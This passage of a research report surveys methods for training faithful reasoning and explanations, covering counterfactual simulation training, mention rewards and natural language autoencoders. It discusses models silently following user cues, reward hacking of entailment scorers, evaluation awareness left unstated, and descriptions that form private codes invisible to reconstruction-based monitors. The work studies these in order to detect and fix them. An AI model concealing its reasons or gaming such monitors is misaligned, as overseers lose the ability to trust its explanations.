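FaithRL needs to know in advance which facts a question requires. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, avoid this by comparing the reasoning with the evidence as it stands. For diagnoses of heart disease, they pair the patient's main complaint and history with one other section of the medical record at a time. A frozen entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, then scores the reasoning r against each pair p:

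Δ(p, r) = P(p entails r) − P(p contradicts r)

The reward uses whichever score is furthest from zero. If one section scores 0.9 and another −0.8, the reasoning gets 0.9, so the contradiction has no effect. As in ordinary GRPO, a wrong step also gets the same credit as the steps around it.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were right and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share of lucky guesses (right diagnoses whose reasoning the record contradicts) fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Rewarding only the format and the diagnosis gave slightly better diagnoses (F1 of 57.5 against 54.5) but a much lower average support score (0.56 against 0.77).

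Tamo and colleagues scored their results with a second entailment model, a check that VERITAS lacks for its trained agents. Diagnoses that were both correct and supported still became more common in all five models they trained, but by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 under the entailment model that supplied the reward. They suggest that the second model gave lower scores because it had no medical training. The trained models may also have learned to score well with the particular entailment model used for their reward.

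*GLoC-EHR* (2026), which also works with medical records, tests whether the findings a model cites are enough to predict the outcome once its reasoning is removed. This test favoured shorter lists of findings when used as a reward, so the paper uses it as a loss instead. The change probably affects what the model learns, because ordinary gradients do not pass back to the choice of findings. The loss therefore mainly trains the model to predict the outcome from the findings it has already listed.

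### Whether the model took the route it describes

A model's reasoning can be sufficient for a reader to derive the answer even if the model derived it in a different way. Sufficiency depends only on the text and the reader, so the same text would be just as sufficient if someone had copied it from a textbook. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 leads any reader to 95, although the model added the numbers by a different method.

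Training can also improve sufficiency without making the model's answer depend on the reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally rose, but on some tasks CIR stayed close to zero, so the model was writing derivations that others could follow but that it did not need to reach its answer.

A high CIR rules out that case, but it does not show which parts of the text the model used. A stronger test changes the content of a step. If someone changes the triangle's height from 1.5 to 2, a model that relies on the written numbers should answer 6. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test by altering the win rates in chess analyses.

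Even that would not explain why the model wrote the step. It may have found 4.5 another way and then written down a triangle with that area. If someone changed the written numbers, the final answer would still change to match, but the text would not show how the model found 4.5.

The inference is safer when the model cannot get the answer without writing out steps. On the tasks where reasoning gave an 18-point advantage, the written steps, or at least the extra computation that comes with them, must have helped. If those steps also lead a reader to the answer, they are a reasonable guess at how the model reached it. On tasks where the model does as well by answering directly, the steps provide little evidence of how it reached the answer.

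None of these rewards would expose the model that calls selection sort a bad choice only because the user suggested that answer. Reasoning that cites the running time is enough to support the answer, and so is reasoning that admits to following the hint. Finding out which account is true requires asking again without the hint and checking whether the answer changes.

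## Explanations rewarded for predicting the model's behaviour

Trainers can compare a model's answers with and without a hint, and reward an explanation when it helps a simulator predict those answers. An admission such as "I agreed because your question implied it" can then score well, although fact-checkers would not reward it.

### Predicting an answer without being told it

In the simplest version, the simulator reads a question and an explanation and predicts the answer the model gave with that explanation. An explanation such as "The answer is B" makes this trivial, so Hase and colleagues (2020) designed their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), to control for explanations that give the answer away.

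They run the simulator three times on each example: with the question x alone, with the explanation e alone, and with both. Let s(·) be 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer and 0 otherwise. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator succeeds from the explanation alone, so that s(e) = 1. LAS is then

LAS₁ = average of s(x, e) − s(x) over explanations that leak

LAS₀ = average of s(x, e) − s(x) over explanations that do not leak

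LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Subtracting s(x) removes credit for answers that the simulator could have guessed from the question. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, with these results:

| | Explanations | Right from the question alone | Right from question and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +0.20 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 4 | −0.20 |

The explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 78% to 94%, but LAS is 0. The entire gain came from explanations that leaked the model's answer, and the others lowered the simulator's accuracy.

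Hase and colleagues don't treat leaking as a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leak about 85% of the time on the commonsense dataset CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. The equal weights only stop the leaking majority from dominating the score. Within the leaking group, "The answer is B" still scores as high as a good reason. The weights also make the score noisy when nearly all explanations leak, because half the score then depends on a few examples.

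To check the automatic scores, three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the automatic ones (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated less well (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality followed leakage most closely and did not follow LAS. Rewarding explanations that readers like could therefore encourage models to restate the answer.

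### Training the explainer and the simulator together

Hase and colleagues then trained explanations for this purpose in what they call a multi-agent game. One model answers questions and explains its answers, while a second learns to predict those answers. In the reinforcement learning version, an explanation of the answer ŷ earns

r = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

where p is the simulator's probability for that answer. With α = 0.5, "The answer is B" earns nothing, because both probabilities are 1. An explanation that gives the simulator a probability of 0.9 alongside the question but only 0.4 alone earns 0.25.

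The gains were small. Under the relaxation described earlier, LAS improved by a statistically significant amount only on SNLI, for a model that explained without first seeing its own answer. It rose from −15.8 to −10.1 percentage points, so by this measure the explanations still hurt the simulator's predictions more than they helped. On CoS-E, the penalty reduced another model's leakage from 85.6% to 75.2%. Training the explaining model and the simulator together may have produced explanations that suit the simulator better than a person.

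Having a reader predict the model's answer to a different question avoids much of the leakage problem, because an explanation that restates one answer doesn't automatically reveal another. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this approach counterfactual simulatability and distinguishes two requirements. An explanation is precise if it leads to correct predictions, and general if it lets a reader make predictions about varied new inputs. "I chose B because this question is number 7" might be precise, but it would give a reader almost no help in predicting answers to other questions.

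### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this idea to the reasoning that large models write before they answer. Their main experiments use two-option questions and work as follows:

1. A program adds a cue to each question, such as the user's own opinion or a fake code comment marking one option as correct. Six kinds of cue appear in training and six others only in testing. In 80% of questions the cue favours the wrong answer.
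2. The model answers the question with the cue and, separately, without it.
3. The simulator, another large language model, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts what the model answered without the cue. The reasoning passes if this prediction is right.
4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes.
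5. The model trains on passing reasoning as positive examples and on failed reasoning as negative ones. The whole process repeats for up to six rounds.

The rewriter sees the model's answers with and without the cue, and its instructions largely dictate what to write. If the cue changed the answer, the new reasoning must first argue for the answer given without the cue, then state a change of mind because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the reasoning must state that.

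For a positive example (r⁺, y⁺) and a negative one (r⁻, y⁻), each consisting of reasoning and an answer, the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λ R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term is ordinary teacher forcing. The second, called an unlikelihood loss, falls as the negative example becomes less probable. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

If p in the second term is the probability of the entire text, the term has almost no effect. A passage of over a hundred words has a tiny probability even when the model wrote it, so log(1 − p) is close to zero. The method has more effect when applied token by token, as its inventors used it. Hase and Potts saw little difference between λ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 in early tests, so the negative examples may have mattered less than one would expect from the formula.

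R gives extra weight to reasoning that makes the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. A second simulator, which sees the answer but not the reasoning, identifies these cases, and they get a weight of 5. In most of them, the cue changed the model's answer, so training on them teaches the model to admit following cues but, as a side effect, also to follow them. Hase and Potts report that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, while higher weights could increase it. They also mix in the model's answers to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

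### More admissions, few false ones

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, monitor recall on SNLI rose from 12% to 87%. Monitor recall is the share of cue-influenced answers for which the simulator detected the influence. The false-positive rate, the share of uninfluenced answers that the simulator wrongly attributed to the cue, stayed below 3%.

To combine the two rates, Hase and Potts use the G-mean:

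G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

Across four datasets of entailment, ethics and law questions, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. The SNLI recall figures alone imply a rise of at least 57 points, so they may come from a different run, but the improvement is very large either way. The improvement came from the reasoning, because the simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before.

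One question in the ethics data asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and answered no, without saying that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The model was as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now tell from its explanation. The reward does not measure whether following the user is a good idea.

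The effect carried over to new subjects. Training a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on exam questions with cues raised its G-mean from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical questions and from 0.55 to 0.90 on school science. Training usually lowered accuracy on the task itself by one or two points.

Asking for honesty in the prompt worked less well than training. Qwen3-235B improved by 11 points when the prompt described the simulation test in detail, compared with 36 after training. Size alone did not help. The 4-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter Qwen models both had a G-mean of 35% on unseen cues before training, and 61% and 70% after it.

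### Small gains on ordinary questions

Cues are artificial, so Hase and Potts also had a language model write a related question for each original question. In one example, the model being explained had to say whether "The man is hiking" follows from a description of a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground. In the related question, the man was on a mountain trail, and the model answered no to both questions.

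Before training, its reasoning on the first question was that he might be on a street, so the simulator predicted a yes for the trail. After training, its reasoning was that he might just be standing there, and the simulator correctly predicted a no.

Such improvements were rare. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and part of that came from changes in the answers rather than the reasoning. The fairest measure is how much the reasoning adds to the accuracy of a simulator already given the answer. This rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on one ethics dataset. On another ethics dataset and on the law questions, the model's answers became easier to predict but the reasoning didn't help. There was no gain on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

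One likely reason is that the model can't tell which related question the simulator will get. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue in the second question instead of the first. The model then had to explain how it would react to a cue it had not yet seen, and it guessed which of the six cues to discuss. The same problem arises when the model reasons about a hiker, since the next question might change the location, the equipment or what the man is doing.

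Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for related questions, and found that training on one kind of question did not help with the other.

### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

A trainer using this reward can either rewrite failed reasoning or sample more responses in the hope that one is better. Hase and Potts compared these two approaches on MMLU questions with cues. One version took a single sample per question and rewrote the failures, and the other took eight samples per question without rewriting any.

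| | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on unseen cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length of reasoning, before and after | 137 → 133 words | 137 → 187 words |

Hase and Potts gave reinforcement learning its most favourable simulator, one that reasons before predicting. With their usual simulator, it did much worse.

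The advantage makes sense because the rewriter already has access to what the model would have said without the cue. Reinforcement learning can reward an admission only when the model happens to produce one. If the model admitted a cue's influence in 12% of its samples, 36% of groups of eight would contain no admission to reward. This reliance on sampling may also explain the longer reasoning under reinforcement learning. Longer samples were probably more likely to mention the cue, so the reward favoured length as well as admission.

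This comparison doesn't show that rewriting would beat GRPO. The reinforcement learning version appears to have used the same loss, with samples sorted into positive and negative examples and five passes over each round's data. GRPO uses fresh samples and calculates advantages within each group, so it might do better.

Rewriting also depends on an editor that can produce passing text. The editor succeeded almost every time for cues, where the script specifies what to write, but at best 70–80% of the time for related questions. For related questions, Hase and Potts took sixteen samples per question and used rewriting when none of them contained passing reasoning.

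### Cues that argue against an answer

Some cues count against an option, such as a comment calling it "INCORRECT". These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers nearly as often as cues in favour of an option did (18% compared with 22%). But training hardly helped the model acknowledge their influence, raising the G-mean from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72%.

The training data included these negative cues, and the model learned to handle the training examples perfectly but failed on new questions with the same four cues. Hase and Potts point to language models' known difficulties with negation. Another possibility is that the model had learned something narrower than identifying what changed its answer. A model with that general ability should be able to report a warning as easily as a recommendation.

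### Rewarding a mention of what changed the answer

A simpler reward does without a simulator. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, add something to a question and record whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the explanation should mention the addition, and otherwise it shouldn't:

reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

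where I is 1 if the addition changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentions it. Half of the examples in the data have I = 1, so always or never mentioning the addition earns 0.5 on average.

They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with GRPO, sampling sixteen explanations per prompt. They trained some models on random single words inserted into the question, and others on statements such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success with Phi-CCT, the correlation between I and M. If errors split evenly between the two kinds, a correlation of 0.66 means that mention and influence agree 83% of the time.

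| What the program added | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random word, familiar datasets | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Random word, new datasets | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Someone's opinion, familiar datasets | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Someone's opinion, new datasets | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The models learned the task on familiar datasets, but only Qwen3-8B with opinions carried it over well to new ones. Cheah and colleagues also write that training Llama on random words raised its score on opinions to 0.178, and suggest that it had learned an abstract rule. But their results table gives that score for the opposite direction, training on opinions and testing on random words. The score for training on random words and testing on opinions is 0.057, hardly different from the 0.038 before training.

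They also used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. Qwen's yes-or-no answers reached correlations of 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions, but models trained this way still struggled to mention the influence in their explanations, much as correct tags came with wrong prose in the code experiment. Rewarding the explanations directly did change them.

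Two printed examples show that the reward for a mention is crude. In one, the inserted word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer. The trained model's explanation earned full reward for dismissing the idea of directions in "a tutorially organized fashion", though it never said that the word had affected its choice. In the other, "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer. The untrained model explained that nothing in the first sentence confirmed the smiling, which was probably the real reason for the change, but it earned nothing because it didn't use the exact word.

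With opinions, a model could also score well by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's, with no insight into how it chose. This works because the added opinion always favours a wrong answer, so a model that agrees with it has usually been swayed by it. No such simple rule works for random words, which may be why the scores for them were lower.

The fact used to check an explanation can also go out of date. Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed the untrained model's answers and kept those labels throughout training, even though the model's behaviour may have shifted. They acknowledge this and recommend measuring the additions' influence again at each step. Hase and Potts remeasure it at the start of each round.

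Supervised training is another way to teach such explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs the target text, which in the simplest case is the word in the input that influenced the model's prediction. These targets also become outdated during training, because they describe the model as it was before it was trained on them.

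### A separate model as the explainer

The model that writes the explanation can be different from the model it describes. In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (ICML 2026), Malladi and Srivastava used GRPO to train OPeX, an 8-billion-parameter model that describes how another model classifies its inputs.

The reward has two parts. Recoverability measures whether a reader can use the explanation to reproduce the classifier's predictions on examples already seen, and simulatability measures whether a reader can use it to predict the classifier's behaviour on new ones. Rewarding recoverability alone would allow leakage, because an explanation could just list the known predictions. Such a list would be of little use for new examples, so simulatability favours rules that generalise.

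OPeX reached about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, ahead of GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and human-written explanations. In a user study, people classified examples 15% more accurately with its explanations than with those of competent baselines. The user study is valuable because both Hase and Potts, and Cheah and colleagues, scored their explanations only with models or programs.

Malladi and Srivastava call this behavioural faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects and predicts what a model observably does. In this report's terms, such explanations are correct about behaviour. For example, an OPeX explanation that a loan classifier "rejects applicants with low incomes" could predict every tested decision even if the classifier relied on postcodes that happened to track income in those examples.

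### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

A simulator can predict a model's answers by being good at the same task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a task description and the names of the possible classes. On several datasets, these simulators still matched the classifier's predictions more than 70% of the time. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases by design, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. The simulators must therefore have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any explanation.

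Adding explanations changed little. Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" made the simulators depend on the information they were given, but it also reintroduced leakage, and the best-scoring "explanation" was a baseline that only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend that every comparison include such a baseline and many examples the classifier got wrong.

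This weakness matters most for related questions like the one about the hiker, where the reasoning added at most 3 points. Hase and Potts reduced the problem by selecting questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer. The weakness affects the results with cues much less, because the simulator rarely guessed that a cue had changed the answer when it didn't see the reasoning.

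### A habit of confessing

A model trained on scripted admissions might learn to report being influenced whenever a cue appears. Its recall would be perfect, but every uninfluenced answer would count as a false positive, so the G-mean would be zero. The false-positive rate of under 3% on SNLI rules this out.

It also makes it unlikely that the model simply confesses whenever its answer agrees with the cue. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time without a cue. The cue favours the right answer in 20% of questions, so it will match the model's uncued answer in about 26% of questions (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). A model that confessed at every match would do so falsely in all of those cases, giving a false-positive rate of at least 26%. The trained model must therefore have distinguished between agreeing with a cue and being swayed by it.

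Results on unseen cues and new subjects are also evidence that the models did not just memorise a response to particular phrases. But the evidence isn't uniform. Among the Qwen models tested on unseen cues, the one with 30 billion parameters admitted real influence more often than the largest one but also made more false confessions. An earlier method, verbalization finetuning, trains models on reasoning rewritten to disclose the cue's influence. In a comparison by Hase and Potts, it had lower recall and more false positives than their method, and it improved the G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for theirs. Their method may have done better partly because its rewriter also produces examples in which the model correctly denies being influenced.

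A low false-positive rate still doesn't prove that the model has special access to its own workings. It could solve the problem, see that its solution differs from the cue, and infer that the cue must explain its answer. An outside model trained on the same examples might learn to make the same inference equally well, but Hase and Potts did not train one for comparison. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence of self-knowledge in models without this training. It found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

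### Predicting behaviour and finding its cause

An explanation that predicts behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about the cause. In the donut case, the user's opinion might have worked in at least two ways. The model might have judged the act wrong and then answered no to please the user, or the opinion might have led it to judge the act harmless from the start. The simulator predicts correctly from either account, because in both the model answers no with the opinion and yes without it, but the rewriter always gives the first account.

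Training may also make that account true by changing how the model reaches its answers. The reasoning comes before the answer, so a model that writes "I will adjust my response" is then likely to do so, and its deference now depends on what it wrote. The explanation would be more faithful than before, but it would reveal little about how the model reached its answers before training.

In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Anthropic argues for testing explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour, because the true causes of that behaviour are usually unknown. Its researchers edited prompts and measured how the behaviour changed, over 30 responses per edit in the example they show. Models trained to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour could also do so in settings absent from their training.

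Correctly predicting the model's behaviour is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a medical model defers to the doctor's stated opinion can act on a correct prediction, whatever the mechanism. Testing a wider range of edits can also rule out some false explanations, such as the one about incomes and postcodes, if someone varies the two separately. But edits to the input can't distinguish two mechanisms that respond to every edit in the same way. Distinguishing them requires evidence from the activations, or a judge that receives causal evidence along with the explanation.

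## Descriptions of activations rewarded for reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activation in English and score the description by how well another network can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. By November, other researchers had shown that a description can score well even when many of its specific claims are false.

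### How the two networks learn

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation h, and the code is an English description z of up to about 500 tokens. One network, the verbalizer, writes the description. It receives the activation in place of a word's embedding, inside a prompt for an explanation of the activation. A second network, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector AR(z). Both networks begin as copies of the model whose activations are being described.

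The verbalizer's reward is the negative squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

The training program scales the vectors to a fixed length, so the reward depends only on their directions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write the same reward as −2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A perfect reconstruction earns 0, one at right angles to the original earns −2, and one pointing the opposite way earns −4.

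The reconstructor takes the description as input, so it can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its words are sampled. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO on groups of descriptions of the same activation. The reconstructor has its own weights, so the gradient doesn't have the extra term that arises when a model is its own verifier. Unlike Lean or the frozen bird classifier, though, the reconstructor is a verifier that is still being trained on the text it scores.

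Training from plain copies was unstable because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on supervised examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists.

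They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The supervised start reached 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8.

The reward does not depend on whether the text is readable English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while FVE rose. A KL penalty guards against this by keeping the verbalizer close to its supervised version. That version also takes the activation as input, so the penalty favours what it would have written about the same activation. The penalty protects accuracy only as far as the supervised start taught it, and Claude's lists were guesses made from the text.

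Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much initial training matters by starting one pair on deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B activations, this pair reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal pair. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal pair. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal pair's figure from 21%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using Claude models and a different measure, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

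### What auditors found with the descriptions

Despite such errors, the descriptions have led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

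They also edited descriptions to change what a model wrote. The description of the model's activation after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead only about half the time.

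Researchers also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about it. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts gave the same signal, both about designing evaluations. The signal weakened or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

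Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these experiments show a causal connection but dispute the descriptions' account of it. The reconstructor built the added vector from the edited words, so the vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. A state that registers an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would also weaken in realistic prompts, even though it isn't a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure moves in the same direction as the model's suspicion, not that it gives the correct level of suspicion.

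Šekrst and Geld object more strongly to the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". They worry that a regulator could treat a description as testimony, or take the lack of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

### Enough to rebuild the vector

Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation represents.

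Suppose the verbalizer describes an activation taken at the end of the selection-sort code once as "sorting code, quadratic time" and once as "sorting code, linear time". If the stated running time has little effect on the reconstruction, both descriptions might produce a cosine of 0.80 and receive a reward of −0.40. The reward then doesn't favour the true description. If the false one produces a cosine of 0.82, it receives −0.36, and GRPO favours it.

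A reconstructor can come to prefer false wording because of how it learns. Under squared error, its best output for a description is the average of the activations that received that description:

AR(z) = E[h | z]

If the verbalizer often writes "linear" for code with nested loops, the reconstructor learns to turn "linear" into a vector typical of nested loops. That raises the reward for writing "linear" again, so the two networks can settle on a false word that still allows accurate reconstruction.

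*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a convention. Let σ be any consistent, reversible rewriting of the text, such as swapping "linear" and "quadratic" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it, the output is unchanged:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where AV is the verbalizer. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the text gets the opposite meaning. The proof shows only that such a pair could exist. The KL penalty is not part of the score and would discourage the swap if the supervised start had taught the right word.

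### Whether a word matters and whether it is true

In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims. An editing program changes one claim in a description to a false alternative and leaves the rest alone. The reconstructor reads both versions, and the drop in its score shows how much the claim mattered:

Δ = s(z) − s(z′), with s = (cos − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

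Here z′ is the edited description, and c₀ is the average cosine between rebuilt vectors and activations they do not belong to. A score of 0 therefore means chance-level reconstruction, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if Δ exceeds a chosen threshold. This test does not measure whether the claim is true, which needs a separate check.

The edits have to be small. One language model Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time, and its larger rewrites made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. The editor used for the final results succeeded 99.3% of the time.

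On a publicly released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because the test can miss information known to be in the activation. The score mostly reflected the general topic. When Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, it fell only to 0.75, but masking their content words lowered it to 0.04.

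Dingeto then built a setting where the truth is known exactly. A small transformer reads short stories made from a template. Each story gives a name, a place and an object before the point where the verbalizer reads the activation, and an activity and a final discovery after it. The activation cannot contain the last two. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The ordinary pair described it as follows, with a score of 0.94:

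| Word in the description | True? | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words in the description and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" mattered most, although painting came too late for the activation to contain it, so the reconstructor must have been using the word to recover something else. All five ordinary training runs developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on.

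### What an independent reconstructor can show

A false word can help reconstruction because it is related to the right one. If a text mentions a lake and the description says "river", the word is wrong but still helps to place the activation near others about water. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, though the effect was noisy.

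An independent reconstructor, trained without the verbalizer's output, can help tell the two cases apart. It has learned what words usually indicate, so it should still associate "river" with water, but it can't have learned that this particular verbalizer writes "mirror" for some other feature of the story. If changing a false word affects only the original reconstructor's output, the word is probably part of a private code.

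In Dingeto's stories, between 53% and 89% of claims in the slots with suspected codes mattered to the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered to the independent one. True claims still mattered to the independent reconstructor, so it was not simply worse at reconstruction. A second independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions that were worded and ordered differently, gave nearly the same results.

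Paraphrasing alone might miss a code based on false meanings. If "mirror" stands for a compass, a paraphrase may turn it into "looking glass", which the original reconstructor could still read as a compass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French lowered FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code based on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against one based on false meanings.

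*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* ran a different swap on two released pairs, using Gemma's reconstructor to read descriptions written for Qwen and Qwen's to read descriptions written for Gemma. The two models have different activation spaces, so neither reconstructor can rebuild the other model's original vector. The paper instead used the swapped reconstructor to convert both the description and a candidate account of the conversation into its own space, then measured how close they were. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12 percentage points on the original wording but worse by 18 on paraphrased accounts. The paper does not explain this reversal.

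These tests can expose a convention that the second reconstructor does not share, but two reconstructors can agree on a false description. If both were trained on the same mistaken summaries, the tests could miss those mistakes in a description.

### Training the model being described

Dingeto rewarded the Qwen verbalizer for grounded claims, using both filtering and GRPO. The reward rose, but the share of grounded claims in the separate test did not, apparently because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

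The method that worked changes the described model itself. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) adds small linear classifiers that predict chosen facts from the model's hidden states:

L = L_LM + w L_heads

L_LM is the usual next-token loss and w weights the added term. This closely resembles the consistency loss in the code experiment, but here a separately trained verbalizer must then state the facts in words. In the story experiment, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs.

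The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training with classifiers that predicted whether each of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. A control model had the same further training without the classifiers. Dingeto then trained a verbalizer for each model by imitation and then by two rounds of filtering on the reconstruction reward, rather than by GRPO. A stated word counted as true if it appeared in the preceding 64 tokens.

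| | Control | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words stated | 406 | 252 |
| True | 6% | 44% |
| Grounded, threshold 0.02 | 48% | 78% |
| Grounded, threshold 0.05 | 29% | 65% |
| Grounded, threshold 0.10 | 15% | 47% |
| Average reconstruction score | 0.19 | 0.24 |

In the control, 48% of stated words mattered at the lowest threshold but only 6% were true, so at least 42% were false and still mattered. At the highest threshold, that minimum falls to 9%. Both pairs reconstructed activations poorly, and Dingeto reports no swap to an independent reconstructor for Pythia. Some of the false words may therefore have been related to the text, like the river and the lake, rather than part of a private code.

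RECAP made the descriptions more truthful. The verbalizer stated fewer words than the control, but about 112 of them were true, compared with 25 in the control. The result held across three versions of the RECAP model, in which 44% to 46% of stated words were true. False wording that mattered still made up at least a third of stated words at the lowest threshold.

The remaining errors came largely from turning the activation into text. Dingeto set a probe to find the same share of the words present as the verbalizer did. About 80% of the words the probe picked were present, compared with 44% to 63% for different versions of the verbalizer. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

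The gain in decodability from RECAP also depends on continuing to use the added classifiers. When Dingeto trained the model further without them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The model also may not use a fact that can be decoded from its activations. Replacing the activation that held the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour. In this report's terms, RECAP can make a description more correct about what an activation contains, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer.

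### True accounts and near misses

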